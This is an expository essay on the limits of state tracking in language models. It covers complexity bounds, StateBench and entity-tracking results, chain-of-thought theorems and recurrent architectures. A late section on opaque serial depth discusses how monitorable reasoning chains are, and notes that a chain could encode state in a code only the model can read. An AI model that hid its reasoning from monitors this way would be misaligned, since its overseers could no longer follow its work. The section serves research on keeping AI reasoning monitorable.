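A reader can find Ana's final room by working backwards. Ana took her last room from Cleo, who got it from Eve. Without the remark about the waiter, the reader has to continue through Dev, Cleo and Ben to Ana, who started in room 1, so the answer requires composing all six swaps. With the remark, the reader can stop at Eve and compose only two. If the narrator had ended with "Ana went back to room 1", the reader would not need to compose any.

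The remark helps only with questions whose answers trace back to Eve's room at that moment. Cleo ends up in the room that Ana took from Ben in the first swap, so the remark doesn't help find her. A full list of who is where at that moment would make the earlier swaps irrelevant for everyone.

If such a list appears at least once every 16 swaps, a network never has to compose more than 16. It can find the latest list with attention and merge the swaps since then in four rounds, however long the story is. Irregular lists can work too. If the text has a one in ten chance of listing all the rooms after each swap, the last 64 swaps pass without a list in only about 0.1% of cases, so a network that can compose 64 swaps is right almost every time. Text that often restates its facts is the best case for the reply, because it is easy at any length.

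### Measuring the levels with StateBench

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tests the four levels under matched conditions. Each problem gives starting values for 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and lists 8 to about 64,000 assignments, and the model must report the final values. The researchers first generate a problem at the hardest level, which mixes swaps with 1 to 64 assignments of new constants. Each swap uses a temporary variable to hold one value, so it takes three assignments by reference.

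They then derive the easier problems by rewriting the assignments. For self-reference, they replace each assignment that copies another variable with an addition modulo a fixed number. For overwriting, they directly assign the value that the variable would have copied. For the write-once level, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so nothing changes. The number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update. Each problem has one correct and four incorrect final states and appears in six formats, including code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and people moving between rooms.

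At the hardest level, only the problems with 8 or 16 variables are hard in the sense of the theorem, because only they contain S5. With two or four variables, the swaps rearrange at most four values, too few for S5.

In one experiment, researchers trained models with 275 million parameters from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. The models were transformers, Gated DeltaNet recurrent networks, and hybrids of the two.

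| Level | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | learned the training lengths, failed on much longer problems | near perfect up to 64,000 |
| Overwrite by value | learned the training lengths, failed on much longer problems | near perfect up to 64,000 |
| Self-reference | failed to generalise beyond the training lengths | near perfect up to 64,000 |
| Swap by reference | did not fully learn even the training lengths | perfect at the training lengths, then worse |

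Transformers without position encodings began to fail as soon as problems exceeded the training lengths. Those with rotary position encodings, a common way of marking each token's position, kept working up to roughly ten times those lengths. At the hardest level, one version of Gated DeltaNet also worked up to about ten times the training lengths, while a more restricted version failed immediately beyond them. The hybrids behaved much like their recurrent parts.

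The results at the hardest level agree with the theory, but composition doesn't explain why the transformers failed at the write-once level. Values never change in those problems, so a network could look up the first assignment to each variable. The transformers probably failed because they handle unfamiliar lengths poorly, as they also do on the light switch.

The researchers also tested models pretrained on ordinary text and code, without training them on StateBench. The largest were Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and a hybrid with the same number of parameters. Both did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwriting, with lower accuracy on longer inputs. On swaps by reference, every pretrained model scored at chance at every length, even though only the best result from the six formats counted.

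The models were fairly accurate on overwriting, so trouble with the instructions or answer format is unlikely to explain their failure on swaps. The hybrid's recurrent layers can express S5, so its architecture does not explain the failure either. Ordinary pretraining apparently taught neither model to compose even a few swaps. Format still mattered at the easier levels. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems when the facts were "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, but close to chance when the same problems were written as spreadsheet instructions.

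The researchers asked the strongest commercial models for the final values directly instead of offering five choices. These models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems but fell to chance on self-reference and swaps once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The median StateBench problem has 49 assignments and takes about 1,200 tokens, so this range corresponds very roughly to several hundred to several thousand assignments.

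These reasoning models generate an answer over many forward passes, so the result does not measure what they can do in one pass. The conjectured gap between TC0 and NC1 also cannot explain the failure on self-reference, because even a single fixed-depth pass can in principle add modulo a fixed number.

### What programs require

To connect the four levels with real programs, the researchers compared StateBench with CruxEval, a collection of Python functions used to test whether models can work out a program's output. They traced each program's execution on its given input, unrolled the loops, and measured the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the output. They call this share the program's sensitivity.

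In StateBench, the median sensitivity is 0.08 for write-once and overwriting problems, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swaps. One group of CruxEval programs has very low sensitivity, another has very high sensitivity, and the rest are spread between them. The paper concludes that tracking beyond overwriting is important for evaluating natural code. This conclusion relies on a theorem about how many steps in a problem matter. Under the theorem, that number grows in proportion to the problem's length if repeating some event keeps making a difference, as with the light switch, and more slowly otherwise.

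CruxEval shows that many programs cannot be evaluated by finding the last assignment of a constant, but not how many contain long chains of swaps among five or more values. The evidence therefore does not establish that code often requires S5. High sensitivity does not distinguish adding from swapping, since their medians in StateBench are almost identical. A loop that keeps a running total is sensitive at every step, and so is a loop that appends one letter at a time to a string, although a reader can find the resulting string by copying the letters in order. The theorem also describes how sensitivity grows with length, whereas each CruxEval program gives a single value.

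Models trained directly on swaps were less accurate on problems with higher sensitivity. Ordering the training problems from least to most sensitive made almost no difference, except for a slight gain in transformers with rotary position encodings.

### Chess and its notation

Merrill and colleagues encode permutations as chess games that start with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The record gives only the source and target square of each move. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays six moves: a8 to a7, c8 to c6, a7 to c7, c6 to a6, c7 to c8, and a6 to a8. Between these moves, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1.

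Each of Black's moves runs along a row or column, so it is legal for both a rook and a queen. The same list of moves therefore works wherever the rook is, and you can't tell from the list alone where that is. Similar lists swap any other two pieces. Because the four queens look alike, the final board shows only where the rook is, but working out its position is as hard as working out the position of one ball. Merrill and colleagues add that a normal game could reach the starting position, and that the moves are legal if one ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.

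Standard notation removes the difficulty in this construction because it also names the piece. Every rook move is marked R, so Black's latest R move gives the rook's current square without any need to trace the earlier swaps. Since the queens are interchangeable, the rook's square determines the positions of all five pieces.

Ordinary games need much less composition than this example, even when moves are given only as source and target squares. Identifying the piece on a square requires tracing its moves back to the start. In a game with 40 moves by each side, no piece can move more than 40 times, so six rounds of merging would be enough. A story of 100 swaps, at six moves per side for each swap, would require a game of 600 moves per side.

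### What stories require

Tests of entity tracking, in which a model must work out where things are after a series of events in a text, are closer to ordinary prose. In the most influential, published by Kim and Schuster in 2023, objects enter, leave and move between seven numbered boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) summarises the early results. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed, and GPT-3.5 was the first model to succeed. In 2024, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal found robust tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of code.

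This format does not test the hard kind of composition. A typical instruction, "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", names both the object and its destination. Merrill and colleagues point out that the format is not NC1-complete, whereas a story in which people trade coins is.

Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes resembled a programming puzzle more than a story, so they wrote short narratives about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. They compared the probabilities that models gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, and asked people to choose between similar options under a time limit.

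People were right 79.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell as the number of objects and moves increased. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching the human level at 410 million. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost perfect. Replacing the objects' names with invented words changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on where keys are usually kept.

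The tidying stories are closer to natural prose. Small models handle them well, which supports the view that ordinary tracking is undemanding. But in the examples Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is always the last place named for the object. The stories involve up to four objects and several moves but never require the reader to compose two moves. Drożdż and Heilbron also caution that much larger models still do worse than people at finding plot holes in longer stories.

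Models from the same period did far worse when the text described swaps. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested 2024 models on stories in which three people exchange what they are holding. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3 70B was right 100% of the time after one exchange, 58% after two and 38% after three, where chance is about 33%. GPT-4o was at least 96% accurate on a related task, in which three people standing in a row swapped places up to ten times and the model had to say who stood to the left or right of whom. Depth was not the obstacle for Llama 3, since a model of that size has far more layers than three exchanges require. Its training may have rarely required tracking exchanges, because ordinary stories usually say who ends up with what.

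No corpus study seems to have counted how often ordinary text requires a reader to compose events. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures how far back a reader has to look, which is a different question. For tokens that a model predicts correctly and confidently, it defines the minimal context length as the smallest number of preceding tokens from which the model can still do so. A character's birthplace may require only a search even if it was mentioned 50,000 tokens earlier, while tracking six swaps in the last hundred tokens requires composing them.

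One can write hard compositions in English. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) encodes the events of A5 as everyday sentences and tests models on sequences of length up to 25. As a real-world counterpart, it suggests using remarks such as "I took the bus" and "I walked" to work out where someone is. But if each trip covers a fixed distance in a fixed direction, their order does not matter and addition is enough. The example therefore shows that text can require self-reference, but leaves open whether people often write text that requires A5.

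A direct measurement seems feasible. Wherever a text reveals a fact about its current state, annotators could look back to where the text last stated the relevant facts and count the events since then that a reader has to combine. Such counts for novels, news reports, code and game records would test the reply much better than the benchmarks do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* leaves open where updates beyond overwriting occur in natural data.

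### What follows if composition is rare

If ordinary text rarely requires long compositions, supporters of the prediction argument can explain language models' accuracy without disputing any theorem. But then, as with the rare swap stories, that accuracy is only weak evidence that the models can carry out long compositions. A model that finds the latest statement about each object will predict such text almost as well as one that can update any arrangement, so training will only weakly favour the more general method.

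*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such a shortcut in the boxes task. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the last token before the answer, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, against 50% by chance. Probes for which of the seven boxes held each object stayed below 30%, against about 12% by chance. The model seemed to collect the facts about one box when the question came, instead of keeping track of all seven. Tang and colleagues suspect that tracking all seven was largely unnecessary, because every instruction names the objects it affects.

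The method for removing objects was even more specialised. When an instruction removed an object from a box, the model marked the object itself as gone, regardless of which box it had been in. This gives the right answer in the original test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail on stories where the box matters, and wrote 300 of each kind.

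| Story | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama 3.1 70B wrongly omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes a hat from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and one pill is removed | 56% | 27% |
| A peach is removed from one box and then put into another | 62% | 1% |

Suppressing the mark in a single layer often restored the missing object in the hat and pill stories, which supports the explanation. The larger model made fewer of these errors, so scale appears to help. But it still wrongly left out the object in the hat story about half the time.

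These models tracked the contents of the boxes well enough on the texts researchers tested, but they used a rule that works only when each object appears once and every instruction is accurate. The prediction argument is consistent with such a rule. If the text a model predicts almost never depends on a long series of swaps, accurate prediction is good evidence that the model can find and overwrite facts, but weak evidence that it can compose them. To show that a model can compose facts, supporters would need to test it on texts that require composition, even if such texts are rare in its training data.

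## When the state is carried in written reasoning

Supporters of the prediction argument can also reply that the critics' limit applies to a single pass, while the system that predicts is the whole loop of passes. On this view, the system's computation gets deeper with every token, because a chain of thought lets later passes build on earlier ones.

### One update at a time

Suppose a model reads the four swaps from the first table and, before it answers, writes the arrangement after each one: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA, DCEBA. If every letter is a token, this takes 20 passes. On the pass that writes the second letter of the third arrangement, two arrangements are complete, so the model needs the third swap, which exchanges cups 4 and 2. It therefore copies the letter in cup 4 of the latest complete arrangement, CBEDA, and writes D. This pass has to count the finished arrangements, look up a swap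 and look up a letter. It would have to do the same in a story of 1,000 swaps, so the network needs no extra layers.

Written reasoning helps because each token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. The model chooses the token after the last layer, and the token enters the next pass at the first layer. Later passes can also use the vectors at earlier positions, but a result from layer 10 is available only from layer 11 upwards. A token carries little information, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 120,000 tokens. The arrangement of five balls needs only seven bits, so one token could hold it, but the arrangement of 20 balls in 20 cups needs about 61 bits, or at least four tokens.

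### How many written steps are enough

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) classifies the problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve according to how many tokens it may write before answering.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | only problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
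| proportional to n | all regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

S5 falls under the third row, so a number of written steps proportional to the number of swaps is enough for the swap story.

The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads or writes one cell at a time. Each token the network writes records one step of the machine, giving its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The text doesn't contain the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks for the latest step at which the head wrote there.

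Attention computes averages, which makes this comparison awkward. At step i the network has the position p only as p/i, while at an earlier step j it had the same position as p/j. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by passing the pair p/i and 1/i through layer normalisation, an ordinary part of a transformer that rescales a vector to a standard length. The rescaled pair depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, which is p, so the same position gives the same result at every step. A swap story needs a simpler construction, because the model has to remember only the arrangement and its place in the story.

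This result uses idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove a similar result for ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers, and calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. In their version, depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the text length. They also show that a transformer with that much depth can recognise any regular language without a chain, so the chain gives no advantage on swap stories, though it does on harder problems.

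### How short the chain can be

The second row of the table leaves open whether a chain of logarithmic length can solve S5, because the problems solvable with logarithmic memory include all of NC1. A counting argument shows that, if TC0 differs from NC1, a chain that solves the swap story at every length must grow faster than log n. Suppose the network always writes its most probable token, and its chain has c log2 n tokens from a vocabulary of V. There are then n^(c log2 V) possible chains, which is polynomial in n, so a circuit can test them all at once. For each position in each candidate chain, the circuit runs one pass of the network to check whether it would write that token next. Only one candidate passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from it. The whole procedure takes constant depth, so a network with a chain this short still can't solve problems outside TC0.

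The model may not need to write a step for every swap. If one forward pass can compose ten swaps, the model could write the arrangement only after every tenth swap. The chain would be ten times shorter, but its length would still be proportional to n, the number of swaps. A circuit can look up the combined effect of about log n swaps in a table of polynomial size, so the number of steps needed may grow slightly more slowly than n.

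Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove lower bounds on chain length for several algorithmic problems. The bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors and apply to networks whose attention heads attend only to the highest-scoring positions. Amiri and colleagues point out that transformers seem to need scratchpads even for problems in TC0, such as parity and multiplication, so circuit complexity underestimates how much a model has to write. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) measures difficulty by bandwidth, the amount of information that one pass has to move between parts of its input. Any problem that an algorithm can decide can be broken into steps that each need only constant bandwidth, if the chain can be long enough. In the swap story, each step needs only one swap and one arrangement.

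A network can need a longer chain to learn state tracking than its depth requires. He and colleagues trained four-layer networks on A5 to write only every second product, or every k-th for larger k. These networks all stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every product reached 100%. He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But a chain of every second product also grows with the input, and networks of the same depth could track about 30 events in a single pass when trained with the running product at every position. The networks with shorter chains therefore probably failed because of training rather than depth.

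### Filler tokens

A model can also get filler tokens, or pause tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, which give it more positions to compute in before it answers. These tokens do not depend on anything the model has worked out, so it can process all of them in one pass.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. They write each problem as a logical formula whose variables range over positions in the text. A formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments, and each assignment gets its own filler token. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula at all the tokens in parallel. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London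 and Kanade (2025) use the tokens to represent the gates and wires of a circuit, and also get TC0 for log precision. In their experiments, two-layer networks learned parity with pause tokens but apparently could not learn it without them. Filler can therefore make a problem solvable in practice, but under the usual conjecture it does not let a fixed-depth transformer solve the swap story, because it adds width and no depth.

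The effect on large models varies. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), early tests on commercial models found no benefit, but Greenblatt later found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require three successive lookups. *Think Fast* (2026) appended between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens to problems from many benchmarks and found practically no effect, however many it added. Repeating the question helped a few models moderately. The two findings on counting tokens are compatible, because Greenblatt's result is for a single type of question and the *Think Fast* result is an aggregate. Neither is evidence for or against the bound, because three lookups are a fixed number of steps.

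### What happens when the chain is removed

He and colleagues use the same reasoning about circuits to prove three theorems about any transformer that answers after a chain of thought, however it was trained.

The first is called Necessity. Suppose the model writes its chain and someone replaces it with text that does not depend on the chain's content, such as filler or a restatement of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the task's ceiling, which is the best average accuracy of any shallow circuit, because producing and reading the replacement take only a constant number of passes.

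The second theorem, Depth, is about how the chain is produced. Suppose a shallow circuit generates chains meant to resemble the model's. The distance between the two sources ranges from 0, when they give every set of chains the same probability, to 1, when no chain could come from both. The theorem implies that this distance is at least the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. For a model that is always right on A5, the gap is 59/60, so the distance is at least 0.98. The tokens of a successful chain must therefore build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

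The third, Locality, holds because the model reads its finished chain in a single pass. A shallow circuit given the question and the finished chain can be at least as accurate as the model, so no long sequential work remains once the chain is finished. The theorem doesn't require the chain to state the answer outright or to make sense to a person.

The experiments on small networks agree closely with these predictions. Networks trained to write the running products were right every time on A5, at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced their chains, they were right between 1.48% and 1.88% of the time, against 1.67% by chance. Networks trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer showed the same pattern. At 32 events, these networks were right 71% to 80% of the time with their chains and less than 2% of the time without them.

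Accuracy also fell to chance on addition modulo 60 when the networks had to answer without their chains, although the theorem's upper limit on accuracy for that task is 1. Networks trained on the same sums without a chain solved them at 128 events in one pass. A network that has learned to rely on writing can therefore fall far below the limit. A collapse in accuracy when the chain is removed shows that the model was using the chain, but does not by itself show that the task required one.

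The same caution applies to mathematics benchmarks, whose ceilings nobody knows. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models from 2025, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school contest.

| Change to the chain | Effect |
|---|---|
| Filler in place of the chain | accuracy falls by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500; Qwen3-32B loses 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025 |
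| First 25%, 50% or 75% kept (Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024) | accuracy of 13%, 33% and 60% |
| Sentences shuffled | accuracy changes by at most 4.5 points |
| Tokens shuffled | accuracy falls to that of an empty chain: 0% on AIME, 33% on MATH-500 |

In the truncation test, the remaining part of the chain already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, slightly more often than the model was right. The models were apparently reading off an answer they had already written, which fits Locality. Shuffling the sentences does little harm because one of them still gives the answer. These results concern how a model reads a finished chain and don't show that it could have written the sentences in any order.

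Without a written chain of thought, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. The part of their accuracy that depended on the chain was about the same at every model size.

### Long documents and current models

A chain of reasoning that could in principle carry the state may still contain errors. When Qwen3-32B was given rotations to compose in words and wrote out its reasoning, it found the final orientation 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% of the time with eight. With more than eight, no model that He and colleagues tested was right more than 7.5% of the time.

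Newer models can track much longer sequences with written reasoning. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B to combine permutations of five items. Without visible reasoning, it was right in 3 of 100 cases with two events, and its usual error was to repeat the latest event as the new state. With written reasoning, it was right in 96 of 100 cases with two events and 99 of 100 with four. It made no errors in the tests with 8, 16 and 32 events, where it wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per event. At 64 events it gave the right final state in 24 of 25 cases, but at 256 events only one of four runs was right throughout. As with the older Qwen3 models, a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the failure without reasoning.

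The room-swap documents were a harder test. In November 2026, Lee gave ten models five documents with 1,000 swaps each, asked them not to run code or use tools, and counted an answer as right only if it placed all five people correctly.

| Model, reasoning alone | Documents right, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 carbon-high | 4 |
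| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

One of the five documents happened to end with everyone back in their starting room, so answering "nobody moved" would get that document right. Qwen3.5-397B did return the starting rooms, but it got no document fully right. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document without giving an answer.

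The successful models wrote more reasoning when there were more swaps, as expected if they were updating a written record. The table gives the median number of reasoning tokens per document.

| Swaps | Sonnet 5.5 | Tokens per swap | GPT-6.1 Sol | Tokens per swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 31 | 2,389 | 24 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 30 | 8,169 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 28 | 15,534 | 16 |

Token counts do not show what the tokens contained, so the lower count for GPT-6.1 Sol at 1,000 swaps could mean that it combined several swaps in one step or used a shorter notation.

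Lee also tested reading the swaps separately from combining them. A model received the document in chunks of 50 lines and only listed who swapped with whom. An ordinary program then combined the swaps using a table of the products in S5. All seven models tested this way at every length read every swap correctly and got every document right, including the four that had solved none of the longest documents by reasoning alone. Those four had therefore failed to keep the state up to date, or had run out of room to do so.

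Long chains also need very reliable steps, because one wrong update makes every later state wrong. To get a 1,000-swap document right 95% of the time, a model can make an error in only about one update in 19,500, if errors are independent and never corrected. When two models with 4 billion parameters listed the swaps, one misread one swap in 4,950 and the other misread two in 5,000. Each wrong final answer came from a single misreading.

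Five documents per length are too few to rank the models, and Lee works for a company and was testing their own method. A model that reaches its output limit can also appear to have lost track of the state. Lee gave Claude Opus 5.5 problems of 32,000 tokens from the self-reference level of StateBench, with an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The model was right on all 17 problems it finished and wrong on all 13 it didn't finish.

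### Writing out the state of a program

Some language models are trained to write states down. A code world model learns from records of running programs that list the values of all the variables at each executed line. To predict what a program returns, the model writes such a record line by line. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, reports that one of these models correctly predicted the output of 85% of the programs in CruxEval and 91% of those in HumanEval. Most errors on CruxEval involved text strings, and a few programs ran for so many steps that the record exceeded its limit of about 8,000 tokens.

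Rahmani then gave the model programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables, which is the S5 problem in code. The model wrote the full state after every line, but its accuracy fell as programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 lines. It had to copy each line of the program before applying it, and its errors usually came from copying a line that was not there rather than from a wrong update. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, the model was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines.

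These failures suggest that the chain must also record the model's place in the story. A model that writes only the arrangements has to count them to find the next swap, which is harder to do reliably when the chain is long and many lines look alike. Numbering each arrangement would record the place explicitly.

Brösamle and Eckstein found another sign that long chains are hard for models to read. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a standard search. Models that periodically wrote a summary and continued from it alone reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept one long chain failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models succeeded with longer chains, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

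### What is on the page and what is in the network

When a model follows 1,000 swaps by writing out the arrangement after each one, the loop of passes tracks the state. A single pass does a smaller part of the work, producing output that depends on the latest arrangement and the next swap. The complexity bound doesn't rule this out, so the prediction argument applies. A model that continues such chains accurately has to distinguish between the arrangements it reads and must have learned what a swap does to them.

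The evidence does not suggest that the networks also keep a full running copy of the state in their activations. If they did, the networks trained on A5 would not have dropped to chance when filler replaced their chains. In Rahmani's records, once the model had copied a wrong line, every later state was wrong because the model continued from what it had written. Someone who knows the rules of a game and keeps score on paper can follow the game without remembering the score. But a claim that a network represents the world internally usually means more than that it can update a state it has written down.

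The reply also moves away from the setting in which supporters made their argument. Sutskever's claim was about predicting the next token of existing text, and pretraining scores a model on every token of a document after a single pass. When a swap story reaches "Ball A is now in cup", the network must predict the next token, like every other token, without a scratchpad. The words between the swaps give it more positions to compute in, but the network did not generate them, so like filler they add no depth. The network has a chain of intermediate steps to read only if the story's author restated the arrangement along the way, and in that case the author has already composed the swaps.

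A model that writes its own story can track state more easily, because it can mention where a character is and later rely on having said so. A model that reasons before answering has an even greater advantage. The fixed number of layers does not prevent such models from tracking five balls through a long story. But evidence that they can do it has to come from tests like Lee's, in which the results of models with good general abilities range from perfect to very poor. Low loss on ordinary text is not evidence of this ability, because the network achieved that loss without writing anything first.

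### Opaque serial depth

If a model has to do long sequential work through written tokens, a reader may be able to follow that work. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much a model can do between those tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a point a person could interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, every token interrupts the chain, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning have no more opaque depth than the deepest single pass used to produce them.

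They count depth in simple operations on one or two numbers. A unit that multiplies each of four inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies an activation function has a depth of four: one for the multiplications, two for the sum and one for the activation. The sum takes two because it adds the four numbers in pairs and then adds the two totals. In the same way, a sum over T positions in attention adds log2 T to the depth. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, this method gives the following upper bounds.

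| Model | Upper bound for a text of T tokens | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log2 T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model, while each token of a written chain of thought adds another full pass through the model.

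These are upper bounds because the true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is generally infeasible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead follow the network's own operations and add up the depth along the longest path, but another circuit for the same function might be much shallower.

For the swap story, the bound means that Gemma 3 27B cannot work through 20,000 swaps one after another within a single pass, since that would take at least 20,000 dependent operations. The bound still allows the model to find the arrangement without writing anything down, because an associative scan needs only 15 rounds for 20,000 swaps, which fit easily within a depth of 11,662. But most of the operations counted in that depth are additions inside matrix multiplications, and information can move between positions only once per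 layer, so the figure doesn't suggest that the model can make thousands of state updates in a pass. The measure limits how much sequential work a model can do without writing, but only experiments on the model can show whether it tracks anything that way.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant with more specific rules about what counts as an interpretable point. It counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for Gemma. The paper estimates the depth of an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens as L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per vector and a text of about a million tokens has an estimated depth of 8,900. Adding layers raises the depth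 far more than lengthening the text does. No open model that reasons in written tokens exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over recent years. Models that pass unwritten vectors between steps could far exceed that figure.

Low opaque depth does not guarantee that the written tokens are informative. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as interpretable even if training has made it garbled, because they want developers to be able to calculate opaque depth before training begins. The theorems of He and colleagues do not rule out uninformative tokens either, since a chain could carry the arrangement of the balls in a code that only the model can use. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, although the company's chief scientist puts the depth of its computation within a factor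 of two of GPT-4's. They consider the cause unclear and think that greater depth may have contributed.

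## When the model is recurrent

The bound applies to networks whose number of sequential steps stays fixed as the text grows. Supporters of the prediction argument can therefore reply that the bound applies to transformers and that a different architecture would avoid it. A recurrent network's computation gets deeper with every event it processes, even if it outputs no intermediate steps.

### Five balls in one recurrent layer

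One recurrent layer with 250 units can follow the five balls through a story of any length. Each ball has 50 units, one for each pairing of a cup with one of the ten possible swaps. For example, ball A's unit for cup 3 and the swap of cups 3 and 5 should output 1 if ball A is in cup 3 when that swap happens, and 0 otherwise. It sums the previous outputs of ball A's units whose swap would have left the ball in cup 3, adds 1 if the current event is the swap of cups 3 and 5, and subtracts 1. If the result is negative, it outputs 0.

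In the original story, the first swap moves ball A from cup 1 to cup 3, and the second exchanges cups 3 and 5. At the second swap, this unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the other 49 units for ball A compute zero or less. Four more sets of 50 units track the other four balls. Since every output is 0 or 1, rounding errors cannot build up, and the same weights work for any number of swaps.

The drawback is that the network is slow to train. Unlike a transformer, it has to finish one token before it can start on the next, even though the whole training text is already available.

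### Why S4 and Mamba stay in TC0

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba keep a recurrent state but allow parallel training. Each layer updates a state vector h by the rule

h(i) = A(i) h(i−1) + B(i) x(i)

where x(i) is the input at step i, and A(i) and B(i) are matrices. The rule is linear. Operations such as replacing negative numbers with zero come only between layers, so they cannot act on the state as it passes from step to step. If the state starts at zero, the rule gives, after three steps,

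h(3) = A(3)A(2)B(1)x(1) + A(3)B(2)x(2) + B(3)x(3).

Computing the state therefore requires multiplying some of the matrices A, then adding up the terms. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A(i) depends on the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the state separately, and each matrix product reduces to ordinary products of numbers. Merrill and colleagues prove that constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product with log precision. Adding up the terms also takes constant depth, so a fixed number of such layers stays in TC0, as a transformer does.

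Earlier work showed that linear state-space models can simulate general recurrent networks. Merrill and colleagues explain that the simulation used an unlimited number of layers, so it does not contradict the limits on fixed-depth models.

Their 2024 experiments agreed with the theory. They trained several architectures on the word problems of A5 and two solvable groups, each with 60 elements. Transformers, S4 and Mamba could not learn to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network needed only one. But transformers and state-space models also struggled more than the recurrent network on easier problems. The later result on solvable groups suggests that the bound does not explain those failures, at least for transformers, because suitable weights exist in the idealised model.

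### Transitions that can move things

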